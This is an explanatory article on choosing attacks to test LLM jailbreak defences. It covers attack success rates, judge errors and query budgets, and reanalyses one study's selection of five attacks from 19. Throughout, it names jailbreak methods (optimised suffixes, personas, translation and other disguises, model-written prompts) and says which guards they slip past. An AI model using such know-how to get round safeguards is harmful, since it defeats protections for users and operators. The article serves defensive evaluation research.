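# Choosing the attacks for testing jailbreak defences: undefended models, specific defences or exhaustive testing

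## How jailbreak defences are tested, and three ways to choose the attacks

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, including those for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak attack is a method of wording or generating prompts so that a model answers such a request anyway. Ordinary safety training does not stop every attack, so developers and outside researchers add defences, such as a filter, a rewritten prompt or an extra round of training. Researchers call a model without these additions "undefended", even though it still has its ordinary safety training.

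Researchers measure how much a defence helps by attacking the model with and without it and counting the successful attacks. The result depends on which attacks they choose, and no study runs all of them. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), lists 34 published attack methods, and its own experiments cover 13 attacks and five defences.

### The parts of a test

A test begins with a list of harmful requests. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) uses 100 for most of its experiments, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses 264, with 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. Testers use the attack to turn each request into a jailbreak prompt and send it to the defended model. A judge, now usually another language model, then decides whether the answer provides what was requested. Xu and colleagues point out that the judge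 has to work from the original request, because the attack may have changed the wording so much that the jailbreak prompt no longer shows the intent.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) stress in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that ASR counts goals reached, not attempts that worked, so it rises with the number of attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is 0.98 for p = 0.01 and K = 392. This value of K comes from a published comparison in which one attack had 392 sampled answers per request and its rival had one. The first scored 0.89 and the second 0.31, and Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the two figures measure different things. They also sent plain harmful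 requests, with no jailbreak wording, 50 times each to a small Llama 2 chat model at a high randomness setting and obtained an ASR of 0.83.

A test therefore needs a query budget, which is the number of tries an attack gets per harmful request. This budget has to stay the same when the defence is added. Luo and Han set it between 5 and 80 tries, depending on the type of attack, and count the defence as having failed on a request if any try succeeds.

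Judges make mistakes too. Luo and Han compared four automated judges with their own reading of 500 sampled answers. The best of the four agreed with them on 82% of the answers from undefended models and 90% of those from defended ones. An error rate like that would do little harm to a comparison if it fell evenly on all systems, but it need not. Write α for the true success rate, TPR for the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR for the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The ASR to expect for a single try per request is then

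TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each comply with half of the requests. A judge that is right 80% of the time on both can still estimate compliance at 60% for one and 46% for the other, because its errors overstate compliance on the first and understate it on the second.

The ASR reduction is the drop in ASR when the defence is added, as a percentage of the undefended value. If an attack's ASR falls from 80% to 20%, the reduction is 75%. Luo and Han average this figure over all the attacks in the test, so each attack counts equally, however often real users try it. Testers usually also measure how well the defended model still answers ordinary questions, since a model that refused everything would have an ASR of zero.

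### Types of defence and types of attack

Most defences act at one of four points. An input guard blocks suspicious prompts before they reach the model. It may be a separate classifier trained to recognise harmful text, or a simple statistical check for strings that do not read like natural language. Input modification changes the prompt, for example by adding a reminder to behave responsibly or a string of words that an optimisation program has found makes refusals more likely. An output guard checks the finished answer, usually together with the prompt, and withholds it if it looks harmful. Safety training changes the model itself by training it further on examples of attacks. Luo and Han leave out safety training because it usually requires access to the model's weights (its internal parameters) and substantial computing power, which many people who deploy models lack.

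Optimised suffixes are strings, often gibberish, that an algorithm appends to a request and adjusts step by step until a compliant answer becomes likely. The best-known algorithm, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), needs access to the model's internals, so an attacker targeting a closed commercial model has to build the suffix on an open one and hope it also works on the target. Templates are ready-made wrappers for any request, such as a fictional persona or a code-completion exercise. In a third type of attack, another language model writes the prompts, and some of these methods, such as TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), also revise them based on the target's replies. Other attacks unfold over a whole conversation, but Luo and Han, like Maple and colleagues, consider only single prompts.

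### Choosing the methods and choosing the prompts

Choosing the attacks involves two separate decisions. Researchers first decide which attack methods to include in the test. They also decide whether to build the prompts on the undefended model and replay them against the defended one, or to run each method again with the defence in place.

Chouldechova and colleagues make the second decision explicit by defining a jailbreaking method as a process that takes a system, a set of requests and a judge, and produces a set of prompt transformations. An attack is direct if it is tested on the same system that was used to build it, and a transfer attack if it is tested on a different one. Their main example is transfer from one model to another, but the definition also covers defences, since a model with a guard in front of it is a different system from the model alone.

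Published tests use both replayed and adaptive attacks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports results for several defences and labels them as transfer attacks, meaning that prompts developed against the undefended model were replayed against the same model with each defence. The results are part of the benchmark project *JailbreakBench* (2024), which archives attack prompts as a stable basis of comparison but also accepts adaptive attacks and scores them with the same metrics. In the procedure of Xu and colleagues, the attacking program refines its prompts using feedback from the defended system. Luo and Han mostly replay prompts. Their templates come from earlier papers and code repositories, and many of their suffixes come from the same repositories or from running the published code on open models beforehand.

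So a study can include a strong attack method and still give it a weak trial. A suffix that an algorithm tuned on the undefended model contains nothing meant to get past a guard. If the guard blocks it, the test shows that the guard stops that suffix, but not what the same algorithm would find if it ran with the guard switched on.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) object to testing defences with fixed sets of old prompts. They object almost as strongly to studies that run a general-purpose algorithm such as GCG, unchanged and with little compute, against a defence it was never designed for. They use "adaptive attacker" to mean one who changes strategy to counter the defence's design and puts substantial resources into doing so.

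### Three selection rules

The simplest rule is to try a collection of attacks on undefended models and keep those that work best. Luo and Han do this, cutting 19 attacks to five before they test any of their 15 defences. The rule's main advantage is that the selection doesn't depend on how any defence performs, so it cannot be rigged for or against one. It also excludes attacks that rarely succeed on the undefended model, which leave almost no successes for a defence to prevent, so their ASR reduction is mostly noise. Luo and Han also choose within groups of similar attacks to keep some variety. Maple and colleagues take representative attacks from each of eight categories, selecting for coverage rather than strength, but they too choose without reference to a particular defence.

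Another rule is to design or optimise the attacks against each defence in turn. The argument for it comes from computer security, where evaluators assume that the attacker knows how the system works and has plenty of computing power. Nasr and colleagues add that a static set consists of prompts that worked on earlier models. Many defences learn from examples of known attacks, and a low ASR on similar examples may show only that the defence has learned those examples. By designing attacks for each defence they broke 12 published ones, most of them with an ASR above 90%, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. (Several of the 12 protect against prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model processes, and not against jailbreaks.)

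Researchers can also run every attack they have against every defence instead of selecting some, because a short list can miss weaknesses. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a project that turns published attack papers into working code, tested 30 attacks on ten models and argues that small or outdated collections miss newer attack mechanisms and hide narrow blind spots. Its results partly support this. Twenty of the attacks reached an ASR of at least 50% on six or more of the models. The other ten did not, and a researcher who tried one of those on a few models that resisted it could easily have dropped it. The project tested attacks across models rather than defences, but a narrow weakness in a defence would be just as easy to overlook.

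However, a full grid covers only the attack methods the researchers have collected. It also doesn't determine whether they replay prompts or adapt them to each defence. If they fill the grid with replayed prompts, it includes every method they have but no attack adapted to a defence.

Luo and Han explain in their paper's limitations section why they selected attacks using undefended models. They acknowledge that this approach may miss attacks that target specific defences, but they consider the alternatives worse. They argue that attacks selected against particular defences could look "cherry-picked" and that exhaustive testing would be "prohibitively expensive". They ask readers to interpret the results with this choice in mind.

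The point about expense is plausible, though the passage gives no figure. Nineteen attacks and 15 defences make 285 pairs for each model, and the paper is about combining defences, which adds more tests. The point about cherry-picking applies only to some tests. If researchers pick the five attacks that do the most damage to defence A and then use them to compare A with B, the comparison is unfair to A. But if A is the only defence under test and the researchers want to know whether it can be broken, they need to look for the attack that does the most damage.

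### Two questions a test can answer

People may test several defences under the same conditions to see which does better, or test a single defence they are about to rely on to see whether it will withstand a determined attacker. In both cases they report an attack success rate (ASR), and the two figures can look alike.

Chouldechova and colleagues require that the figures in a comparison estimate the same underlying quantity: the same kinds of harmful request, the same standard of success and the same conditions for the attacker. They liken a comparison that fails this test to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, a mismatch that careful statistics cannot correct. By this standard, a fixed set of attacks with fixed budgets has a clear advantage over attacks tailored to each defence, because with tailored attacks a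 difference in ASR may reflect how hard or how cleverly the researchers attacked each defence. Nasr and colleagues, who used whichever attack they thought most likely to succeed against each defence, state that their robustness numbers are not necessarily comparable across defences and that they did not set out to compare them.

They wanted to know whether each defence holds, and comparability hardly matters for that purpose. One reliable attack is enough to show that a defence fails. If the attack does not succeed, a better attacker might still have got through, so the most a test can do, in their words, is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". How much a low ASR shows therefore depends on the effort put into the attack, and replaying a template takes very little.

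Read this way, the two papers disagree less than their language suggests. Luo and Han mainly want to rank defences and combinations of defences, and a shared set of attacks suits that aim. Nasr and colleagues want to know whether defences break, and a shared set of old prompts is close to useless for that.

But the question only partly determines which rule to use. Luo and Han recommend one combination of defences for security-critical systems, and the operator of such a system presumably worries about attackers who will study the defence before attacking it. That operator needs a ranking of defences under adaptive attack, which requires attacks designed for each defence and equal effort against all of them. Equal query budgets help, but they do not equalise the attack designers' skill or the time they spend on each defence.

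## How the choice of attacks changes the score of a defence

Some effects of the choice of attacks follow from the definitions of the scores alone. They are easiest to see with a guard that can only block, because blocking never leads to a harmful answer that the model would not have given anyway.

### Undefended ASR and pass rate

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, state the condition formally: an attack on a guarded model succeeds only if the guard allows the prompt or answer and the judge finds the answer harmful. Take the attempts that would succeed on the undefended model, and call the share of them that the guard lets through the pass rate. Then

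defended ASR = undefended ASR × pass rate.

Suppose attack A has an undefended ASR of 90% and a pass rate of 5%, meaning that the guard lets through 5% of the attacks that succeed without it. The defended ASR is then 4.5%. Attack B has an undefended ASR of 60% and a pass rate of 80%, so its defended ASR is 48%. The same guard therefore reduces ASR by 95% when tested with A alone, but by only 20% when tested with B alone. A researcher who keeps only the attack with the highest undefended ASR will choose A.

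For a guard of this kind, the ASR reduction is one minus the pass rate, because the undefended ASR cancels out. Choosing attacks by undefended ASR therefore means choosing them by a number that doesn't directly affect the reduction.

Multiplying a guard's pass rate by the undefended attack success rate (ASR) gives the defended ASR only if the pass rate is measured on attempts that would succeed without the guard. Wang and colleagues report a Pass Guardrail Rate, which for an input guard covers all malicious prompts, including those the model would have refused by itself. Suppose 50 of 100 attempts would succeed without the guard, and the guard lets through 10 of these and 40 of the other 50. The Pass Guardrail Rate is then 50%, and multiplying it by the undefended ASR gives 25%, but the defended ASR is only 10%.

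The formula still works when the attacker gets several tries per request, provided the pass rate counts requests instead of attempts. Among the requests on which the attack would have succeeded without the guard, the pass rate is then the share where at least one successful attempt gets past it. This share rises with the number of tries. Suppose each try succeeds half the time without the guard, and the guard independently stops 95% of successful tries. If tries are also independent of one another, each has a 2.5% chance of succeeding against the guard. Over 36 tries, the attack would succeed on almost every request without the guard and on 1 − 0.975^36, or about 60%, with it. The guard therefore cuts the attack's success rate by 95% when the attacker has one try and by about 40% when the attacker has 36.

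The formula is exact only if the guard is tested on the same attempts that produced the undefended score. If researchers rerun the attack, the defended score can exceed the undefended one by chance. In Luo and Han's tests, one attack that uses a language model to write its prompts succeeded 91% of the time without a defence and 94% of the time with a filter that can only block attempts.

### What a dropped attack can hide

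A guard that only blocks cannot raise an attack's ASR above its ASR on the undefended model. Leaving out an attack that succeeds on 4% of requests to the undefended model therefore hides at most 4 points of ASR, while leaving out one that succeeds on 90% may hide up to 90.

Dropping weak attacks does little harm. Dropping strong ones is riskier, whether to save money or because they resemble an attack already on the list. Luo and Han dropped an attack that had succeeded on 99% and 100% of requests on the two models they later used to test defences. It may well have had the same pass rates as the similar attack they kept instead, but scores on undefended models cannot show that.

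The limit applies only to the same model and the same query budget. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plain harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model and scored the answers with a Qwen3 model that rates how specific and convincing each one is. By this measure, no request succeeded with one answer per request, but half succeeded with 100 answers per request. A rough manual reading put the second figure at 42%. Plain repetition therefore looks worthless at the smaller budget, but leaving it out of a test at the larger budget could hide successes on up to 50% of requests.

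The limit also applies to each attack separately. Ten dropped attacks that each succeed on 5% of requests may succeed on different requests, so an attacker who runs all ten could succeed on 50%.

Defences that change the prompt or the model do not obey the limit at all, because the model now produces a new answer. Let s be the share of successful attempts that still succeed with the defence in place, and n the share of failed attempts that now succeed. Then

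defended ASR = undefended ASR × s + (1 − undefended ASR) × n.

A guard that only blocks has n = 0, but other defences can have a larger n. For instance, an added instruction to read the request carefully might help a model decode a scrambled request that it previously failed to understand. If an attack never works on the undefended model, its defended ASR equals n. A sensible defence would be expected to have a small n, but the undefended score does not guarantee this.

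The limit also does not hold for attacks rewritten for the defence, because a rewritten attack has its own undefended ASR and pass rate, and the original's score does not cap either. An attacker may accept a lower undefended ASR in exchange for getting past the guard more often. For example, if rewriting attack A lowers its undefended ASR from 90% to 50% but raises its pass rate from 5% to 60%, its defended ASR rises from 4.5% to 30%. Testers who chose attacks by their undefended ASR would discard the rewrite, even though it succeeds more often against the defence.

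### When the ranking of defences changes

Distorted scores matter less if every defence's score is distorted equally. We can see when the distortion is unequal by adding to the example a second guard that lets through 30% of attack A's successes and 20% of attack B's.

| | No defence | Guard 1 | Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR of attack A | 90% | 4.5% | 27% |
| ASR of attack B | 60% | 48% | 12% |
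| Average ASR reduction | – | 57.5% | 75% |
| Worst-case ASR | 90% | 48% | 27% |

Guard 1 scores much better than guard 2 in a test with attack A alone, but guard 2 has the better average and worst-case scores when the test includes both attacks.

If one guard has a lower pass rate than the other for every attack, any selection of attacks ranks the two correctly. Ranking them correctly by average ASR reduction requires only that the guard with the lower average pass rate on the full list also has the lower average on the chosen attacks. A selection can rank the guards correctly even if it makes both look far better than they are.

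The order of the guards reverses when the attacks that are strongest on undefended models share a feature that only one of the guards detects. This is a realistic worry because guards specialise. Wang and colleagues note that perplexity filters, which flag text that a language model finds improbable, work only against attacks with unreadable suffixes, such as GCG. Guards that look for harmful meaning in a prompt can struggle with attacks that hide it, for example by splitting the request into innocent-looking pieces. If attacks with unreadable suffixes are the strongest on an open model, a perplexity filter will look much better than a guard that looks for harmful meaning. Choosing attacks from several groups makes a reversal less likely, though it can still happen if attacks within a group differ in how well they get past a particular guard.

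### Average and worst-case scores

The highest ASR among the attacks tested is only a lower limit on a defence's worst-case ASR, because an untested attack may have a higher one. Adding attacks can raise this figure but never reduce it.

The choice of attacks can raise or lower the average ASR reduction. In the example, guard 1 has reductions of 95% and 20%, which average 57.5%. Adding three near-copies of attack A raises the average to 80%, while the worst-case ASR stays at 48%. Researchers can therefore make a defence look better on the average by adding attacks it already blocks. Adding these attacks cannot improve the worst-case ASR, but researchers can still improve it by leaving out the attack that succeeds most often.

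An equally weighted average measures how well a defence holds up against an attacker who picks from the list at random, and the worst case against one who has found out which attack works best. In Luo and Han's results, two guard set-ups had nearly identical average reductions, 70.5% and 70.1%, but the most successful attack had a success rate of 97% against the first and 64% against the second.

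An attacker can also choose a different attack for each request, so even the worst-case ASR understates how often an attacker can succeed. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, ran 37 attacks on three models without added defences and scored the usefulness of the answers from 0 to 1. The best single attack averaged about 0.74 on each model, while choosing the best attack for each request raised the average to between 0.95 and 0.99. Some of that gap may be judge error, since the highest of 37 scores is more likely to be one that the judge set too high.

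Sampling luck has a similar effect on the worst-case ASR. If five attacks each succeed on any request with probability 50%, and each gets one try at each of 100 requests, the highest of the five measured ASRs will average about 56%. Adding more attacks to the same test could not have lowered the measured worst case, but it can overstate how well the highest-scoring attack would do if someone ran it again.

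### Lucky scores and small baselines

When researchers choose attacks by their scores on an undefended model, the highest-scoring attacks tend to be good ones that were also lucky. Their scores tend to fall on a second run, with or without a defence, which statisticians call regression to the mean. If the score used for selection also serves as the baseline, the fall looks like an effect of the defence.

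If ten attacks each have a 50% chance of succeeding on any request, and each gets one try at 100 requests, the best of them will score about 58% on average. That attack will score about 50% when rerun with a useless defence in place, so the defence will appear to reduce ASR by 13% in relative terms.

Luo and Han reuse their selection scores as the no-defence baseline. The error is probably small, because the chosen attacks scored between 91% and 100% on the two models in question, so chance could not have inflated the scores much, and because Luo and Han chose the attacks by their average scores over six models. The error would be larger in a study that picked the best of many moderately successful attacks on a single model. Researchers can remove it by running the chosen attacks again without the defence and using only the new scores as the baseline. If the defence is an output guard, they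 can also save the undefended answers and pass those same answers through the guard.

Small baselines also make the ASR reduction sensitive to a few successes. An undefended ASR of 2% on 200 requests means four successes, and each one that still succeeds against the defence lowers the ASR reduction by 25 percentage points. In Luo and Han's tests on GPT-5.4-mini, three of the five attacks had baselines of 2%, 5% and 7.5%. Two defence combinations had average reductions of 92.3% and 90.4%, although their worst-case ASRs were 1% and 21.5%. Summing the five ASRs before calculating the percentage reduction weights each attack by its baseline and changes the results to 98.9% and 84.3%.

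Selection on undefended models removes such attacks only for the models used in the selection. These five were selected on other models, most of them older.

### Judges that count empty answers

A selection of attacks is also only as reliable as the judge that scored them. Many early studies counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. One such study reported an ASR of 43% against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this result, they found the full answers mostly vacuous or incoherent.

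They then compared nine automated judges with the median ratings of five paid annotators, who scored 1,361 answers produced with 17 attacks on four models. The judge that searched for refusal phrases overrated the answers by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its ranking of the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so choosing attacks from the top of its list would have tended to select those that the annotators ranked lower.

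StrongREJECT, the judge that Souly and colleagues propose, scores a refusal as zero and any other answer as the average of two ratings, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing. The judge's two versions had rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.90 with the annotators. The HarmBench judge, which Luo and Han use, reached 0.82, so empty successes should affect their selection much less than if they had used a keyword search.

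Empty answers are common because jailbreak prompts often make the model less capable. Souly and colleagues ran their attacks on Dolphin, a model trained to drop its safety behaviour. Dolphin answers harmful requests even without an attack, so the attacks could change only the quality of its answers. The researchers also gave GPT-4o ordinary exam questions with the attacks applied. In both experiments, the attacks that best prevented refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers most.

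A lenient judge can distort a test of defences in two ways. It can lead researchers to drop an attack that extracts real help and keep one that extracts nonsense. It also marks an output guard as having failed when the guard correctly lets that harmless nonsense through.

Later work suggests that the problem persists. Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks on three small open models. Translation into rarely used languages ranked first under keyword matching, with an average ASR of 96.0%, and last under the Qwen3 judge, with 2.7%. On Vicuna, one of the three models, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed merely translated the request back into English. Under keyword matching, a researcher who could run only two attacks would pick translation and PAIR, in which a language model revises the prompts. Under the Qwen3 judge, they would instead pick a persuasion attack and, by a narrow margin,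 a template of nested fictional scenes.

The query budget can also change which attack a tester would choose. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request led the nested-fiction template by 32 points under the original settings. The rewriting attack fell 50 points behind when Nguyen and colleagues cut it from five searches to one and gave the template five answers per request instead of one. The study is small, and they claim no statistical significance. They also have not validated the Qwen3 judge in this setting, and the same model writes the persuasion attack's prompts, which may have helped that attack.

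More tries also give a judge more chances to be wrong. If it mistakes 1% of harmless answers for harmful ones, and the errors are independent, 50 harmless answers to a request will produce at least one false success about 40% of the time.

The ASRs in the original papers are also hard to compare when shortlisting attacks, because those papers used different judges. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn attacks, compares the ASRs that methods report under their own judges with their ASRs when three judges have to agree. ASRs fell most for methods whose own judges gave permissive yes-or-no verdicts. Knowing which judge model a paper used is not enough to make its ASRs comparable. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that six evaluation methods differed substantially in their agreement with human labels even when they used the same judge model.

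### Conditions for comparing two ASR figures

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of two ASRs. Both ASRs must estimate the same underlying quantity (conceptual coherence), and each must estimate its own quantity accurately (measurement validity).

A test can be invalid before anyone runs an attack, because some of its prompts may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published list of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that it included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. Prompts that aren't clearly harmful raise the undefended ASR and make a defence that correctly lets them through look weak.

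Uneven judge errors can also undermine the selection of attacks. For instance, gibberish suffixes may lead a model to produce off-topic answers that a judge misclassifies as harmful, which would give suffix attacks an undeserved advantage. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method, and correcting the attack success rates where the error rates differ much.

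Judge errors can also distort the comparison of a model with and without a defence. Suppose a defence lowers the true ASR from 40% to 10%, a reduction of 75%. A judge that flags 90% of harmful answers and 20% of harmless ones will report 48% and 27%, a reduction of only 44%. If the defence substitutes a fixed refusal that the judge never flags, and the judge wrongly flags no other answers from the defended model, the reported figures are 48% and 9%, a reduction of 81%.

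Conceptual coherence also matters when selecting attacks, because ranking them on an undefended model means comparing their ASRs. Luo and Han use equal query budgets within each group of similar attacks but different budgets between groups, so the attack with the highest ASR across groups may rank first partly because it was allowed more queries.

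## An experiment whose attacks were chosen on undefended models

Luo and Han wanted to know which defences work best in combination. Earlier comparisons had left this open because they tested defences one at a time. Luo and Han use undefended models to choose attacks, discard defences that spoil ordinary answers, run the chosen attacks against the remaining defences, and then combine the best defences from different points in the pipeline. In every test, the attacker sends single prompts and sees only the text of the replies.

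### How 19 attacks became five

The 19 attacks fall into five groups. The first group uses suffixes optimised on open models. GCG, I-GCG, AmpleGCG and DSN append the suffix directly to the request, while Adaptive places it in a fixed template. The second group restricts the style of the answer and includes Refusal (short for refusal suppression), which discourages the model from refusing. Another group uses fictional personas, such as DAN ("Do Anything Now").

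The attacks in the fourth group disguise the request. Code presents it as a programming task, Flip scrambles the order of the text, MultiJail translates it into nine languages, and SeqBreak hides it in a series of other tasks. The attacks in the last group, TAP, PAP, GPTFuzzer and ReNeLLM, use a second language model to write the prompts. ReNeLLM rewords a request and nests it in another task.

Every attack in a group gets the same number of tries per request, and if an attack has several versions, the tries are split among them. For example, SeqBreak has three templates and gets 12 tries with each, and MultiJail gets four tries in each language. Luo and Han also sent the plain requests the same number of times for comparison. They ran everything on six models: Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives ASRs averaged over the six models.

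| Group | Tries | Plain request | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes | 15 | 30.0% | Adaptive 59.2%, DSN 54.8% | GCG 49.7%, AmpleGCG 43.7%, I-GCG 31.0% |
| Answer style | 5 | 22.7% | Refusal 49.5% | Prefix 35.5%, Wiki 27.2% |
| Personas | 5 | 22.7% | none | DevMode 38.5%, DAN 32.3%, AIM 23.3% |
| Disguises | 36 | 34.3% | SeqBreak 92.5% | Code 86.7%, Flip 69.5%, MultiJail 59.0% |
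| Written by a language model | 80 | 36.8% | ReNeLLM 76.2% | PAP 51.5%, GPTFuzzer 49.2%, TAP 45.5% |

Luo and Han kept two suffix attacks and no personas, although the DevMode persona had a higher average than either of the dropped style attacks. They left out the personas because all three did worse than plain requests on both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, probably because developers now train models against well-known personas. DSN also did worse than plain requests on Claude Sonnet 4 (2% against 5%), but better on GPT-4o.

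### How much the choice depended on the models

Four of the five choices depend little on which models are counted. If only GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 count, Adaptive, Refusal, SeqBreak and ReNeLLM still have the highest averages in their groups. The same is true if only Vicuna and GPT-3.5 count, except that Prefix ties with Refusal.

DSN is the exception, because its ranking depends on Llama 2, where it scored 97% and GCG scored 42%. Without that model, the averages are 51.2% for GCG, 48.6% for AmpleGCG and 46.4% for DSN (calculated from the published scores). DSN had some advantage on Llama 2, since three of its five suffixes came from running the algorithm on that model. This can't fully explain its higher score there, because at least two of GCG's five suffixes also came from Llama 2.

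The averages over six models matter less than they might seem to, because Luo and Han tested the defences on only two of the six, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. They picked these two because most attacks succeed on them, which leaves more room to see a defence working, and because they are cheap to run. But on these two models the averages no longer separate the kept attacks from the dropped ones:

| | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 |
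|---|---|---|
| Kept: Adaptive | 100% | 100% |
| Kept: SeqBreak | 100% | 100% |
| Kept: DSN | 93% | 94% |
| Kept: Refusal | 94% | 92% |
| Kept: ReNeLLM | 91% | 95% |
| Dropped: GCG | 100% | 99% |
| Dropped: AmpleGCG | 98% | 98% |
| Dropped: Code | 99% | 100% |
| Dropped: Flip | 98% | 100% |
| Dropped: MultiJail | 100% | 95% |

On both models, each of these five dropped attacks did at least as well as DSN, Refusal and ReNeLLM, so none was too weak to be informative. Leaving them out could hide almost complete failures. GCG and AmpleGCG resemble DSN closely enough that a guard might well respond to all three alike. This is harder to assume of the attacks that disguise the request, because a guard that detects a harmful request inside a series of tasks may miss one in scrambled text or in another language.

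Vicuna also hardly needs jailbreaking. When Luo and Han sent each plain request 80 times, 98% of the list succeeded, while ReNeLLM succeeded on 91% with the same number of tries. This matters little in a test of guards, which measures whether the guard detects the prompt or the answer. It matters more for a defence that relies on the model's own tendency to refuse, such as a reminder to behave responsibly.

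The selection also removed TAP, which revises its prompts in response to the target's replies and so has some ability to adapt to a defence. A test on undefended models does not measure that ability. On Claude Sonnet 4, where most of the attacks had their lowest scores, TAP succeeded on 17% of requests and ReNeLLM on 12%. The gap is only five requests out of 100 and could be chance, but it is weak evidence that attacks may rank differently on a well-protected model than on permissive ones.

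The scores also may not show each method at its best. Luo and Han replaced some of the commercial models used in the original attacks with open ones, and they translated MultiJail's prompts with Google Translate, whereas its inventors had used native speakers. These were sensible ways to save resources, but a dropped attack may have scored lower than the attacks it was compared with because of the version they ran.

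### From 15 defences to three recommendations

Before attacking the defences, Luo and Han checked how each one affected ordinary answers. They used AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares the defended model's answers with those of a reference model. They ranked the defences within each stage of the pipeline by this measure and kept the best four, then did the same for pairs and larger sets. For example, they dropped OpenAI's moderation filter, which lowered the score by 16.6% as an output guard.

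The experiment therefore tested eleven of the 15 defences against the five attacks and the other four against none. It used the eleven alone and in combination, in 41 set-ups, which with five attacks and two models gives 410 defended ASRs (41 × 5 × 2).

From these results Luo and Han recommend three combinations. For security-critical systems they propose six defences in a row:

- two input guards, Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-OSS-safeguard;
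- a self-reminder, which is a short instruction to the model to answer responsibly;
- three output guards, Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and GuardReasoner.

This combination lowered ASR by 97.4% on average, and no attack succeeded on more than 7% of requests. It also lowered the score for ordinary answers by 9.2% and added about two seconds to the response time.

For services where the quality of answers matters most, they recommend the same two input guards with Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on the output, which gave an average reduction of 94.6%. Where memory is limited, they recommend Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard on the input, which gave 86.7%. One other combination reached 98.2% but reduced the quality of ordinary answers by 14.3%.

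### What each attack contributes to the averages

The table breaks down the published averages by attack for the four input guards that reached the attack stage. Each figure is the mean of the reductions on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, calculated from the published results by dividing the defended ASR for each attack by the undefended one.

| Input guard | Adaptive | DSN | Refusal | SeqBreak | ReNeLLM | Average |
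|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100.0% | 96.8% | 97.8% | 75.5% | 29.1% | 79.9% |
| GPT-OSS-safeguard | 82.5% | 81.3% | 82.3% | 72.0% | 32.2% | 70.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 100.0% | 30.0% | 100.0% | 42.0% | −2.2% | 54.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 0.0% | 98.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | −2.2% | 19.2% |

Every guard in the table comes first, or ties for first, against at least one attack, though sometimes by only one or two requests. A researcher who tested only one attack could therefore have concluded that any of the guards was the best, depending on which attack they chose.

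The perplexity filter's whole score comes from DSN. Without that attack, the filter's average falls from 19.2% to about −0.5%. The average is negative because ReNeLLM happened to score slightly higher on its second run, not because the filter helps attackers.

More attacks of DSN's kind would have had the opposite effect. If GCG and AmpleGCG had stayed in the set and the filter had stopped them as often as it stopped DSN, the filter's average over seven attacks would have been about 42%. That assumption is reasonable for GCG at least, since *JailbreakRadar* (2024), a comparison of attacks that also covers eight external defences, found perplexity filtering effective against it. The paper also found perplexity filtering effective against requests in Zulu, which suggests that the filter might stop some of MultiJail's translations too, but that attack needs only one of its nine languages to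 get through.

Adaptive and DSN belong to the same group, yet the perplexity filter stopped almost all of DSN's successes and none of Adaptive's. This is probably because Adaptive's suffix comes with a readable template, which makes the whole prompt look more natural. Luo and Han had a version of the filter that examines ten tokens (words or parts of words) at a time and might have caught the suffix, but it failed the check on ordinary answers. If they had kept only one suffix attack, it would have been Adaptive, and the filter would have looked useless.

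Including DSN also raises the scores of defences that modify the prompt. One of these, in-context defence, shows the model examples of harmful requests and refusals. Its average reduction is 12.1% with DSN and −0.6% without it. The self-reminder's average reduction falls from 18.1% to 6.0% when DSN is excluded.

The target model makes a large difference here too. Among set-ups that only modify the prompt, in-context defence followed by a self-reminder had the highest average, 30.5%, from 14% on Vicuna and 47% on GPT-3.5. With both in place, Adaptive succeeded on only 22% of requests to GPT-3.5 but still succeeded on every request to Vicuna, since a reminder can't do much for a model that has little tendency to refuse in the first place.

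The ranking of Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-OSS-safeguard can depend on one or two attacks. Prompt Guard 2 blocked Adaptive and Refusal completely, so it would rank higher in a test that used either of them alone. GPT-OSS-safeguard did better against the other three. Meta developed Prompt Guard 2 and trained it on a large corpus of known attacks, which may explain the pattern. Adaptive and Refusal are fixed templates from published work, whereas ReNeLLM has a language model write new prompts. But Prompt Guard 2 also let through many prompts from DSN and SeqBreak, which are fixed and published as well, so familiarity with known attacks can't be the only factor.

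Across all five attacks, WildGuard ranks first among the four input guards, GPT-OSS-safeguard second, Prompt Guard 2 third and the perplexity filter last. Leaving out any one of the attacks does not change this order (arithmetic).

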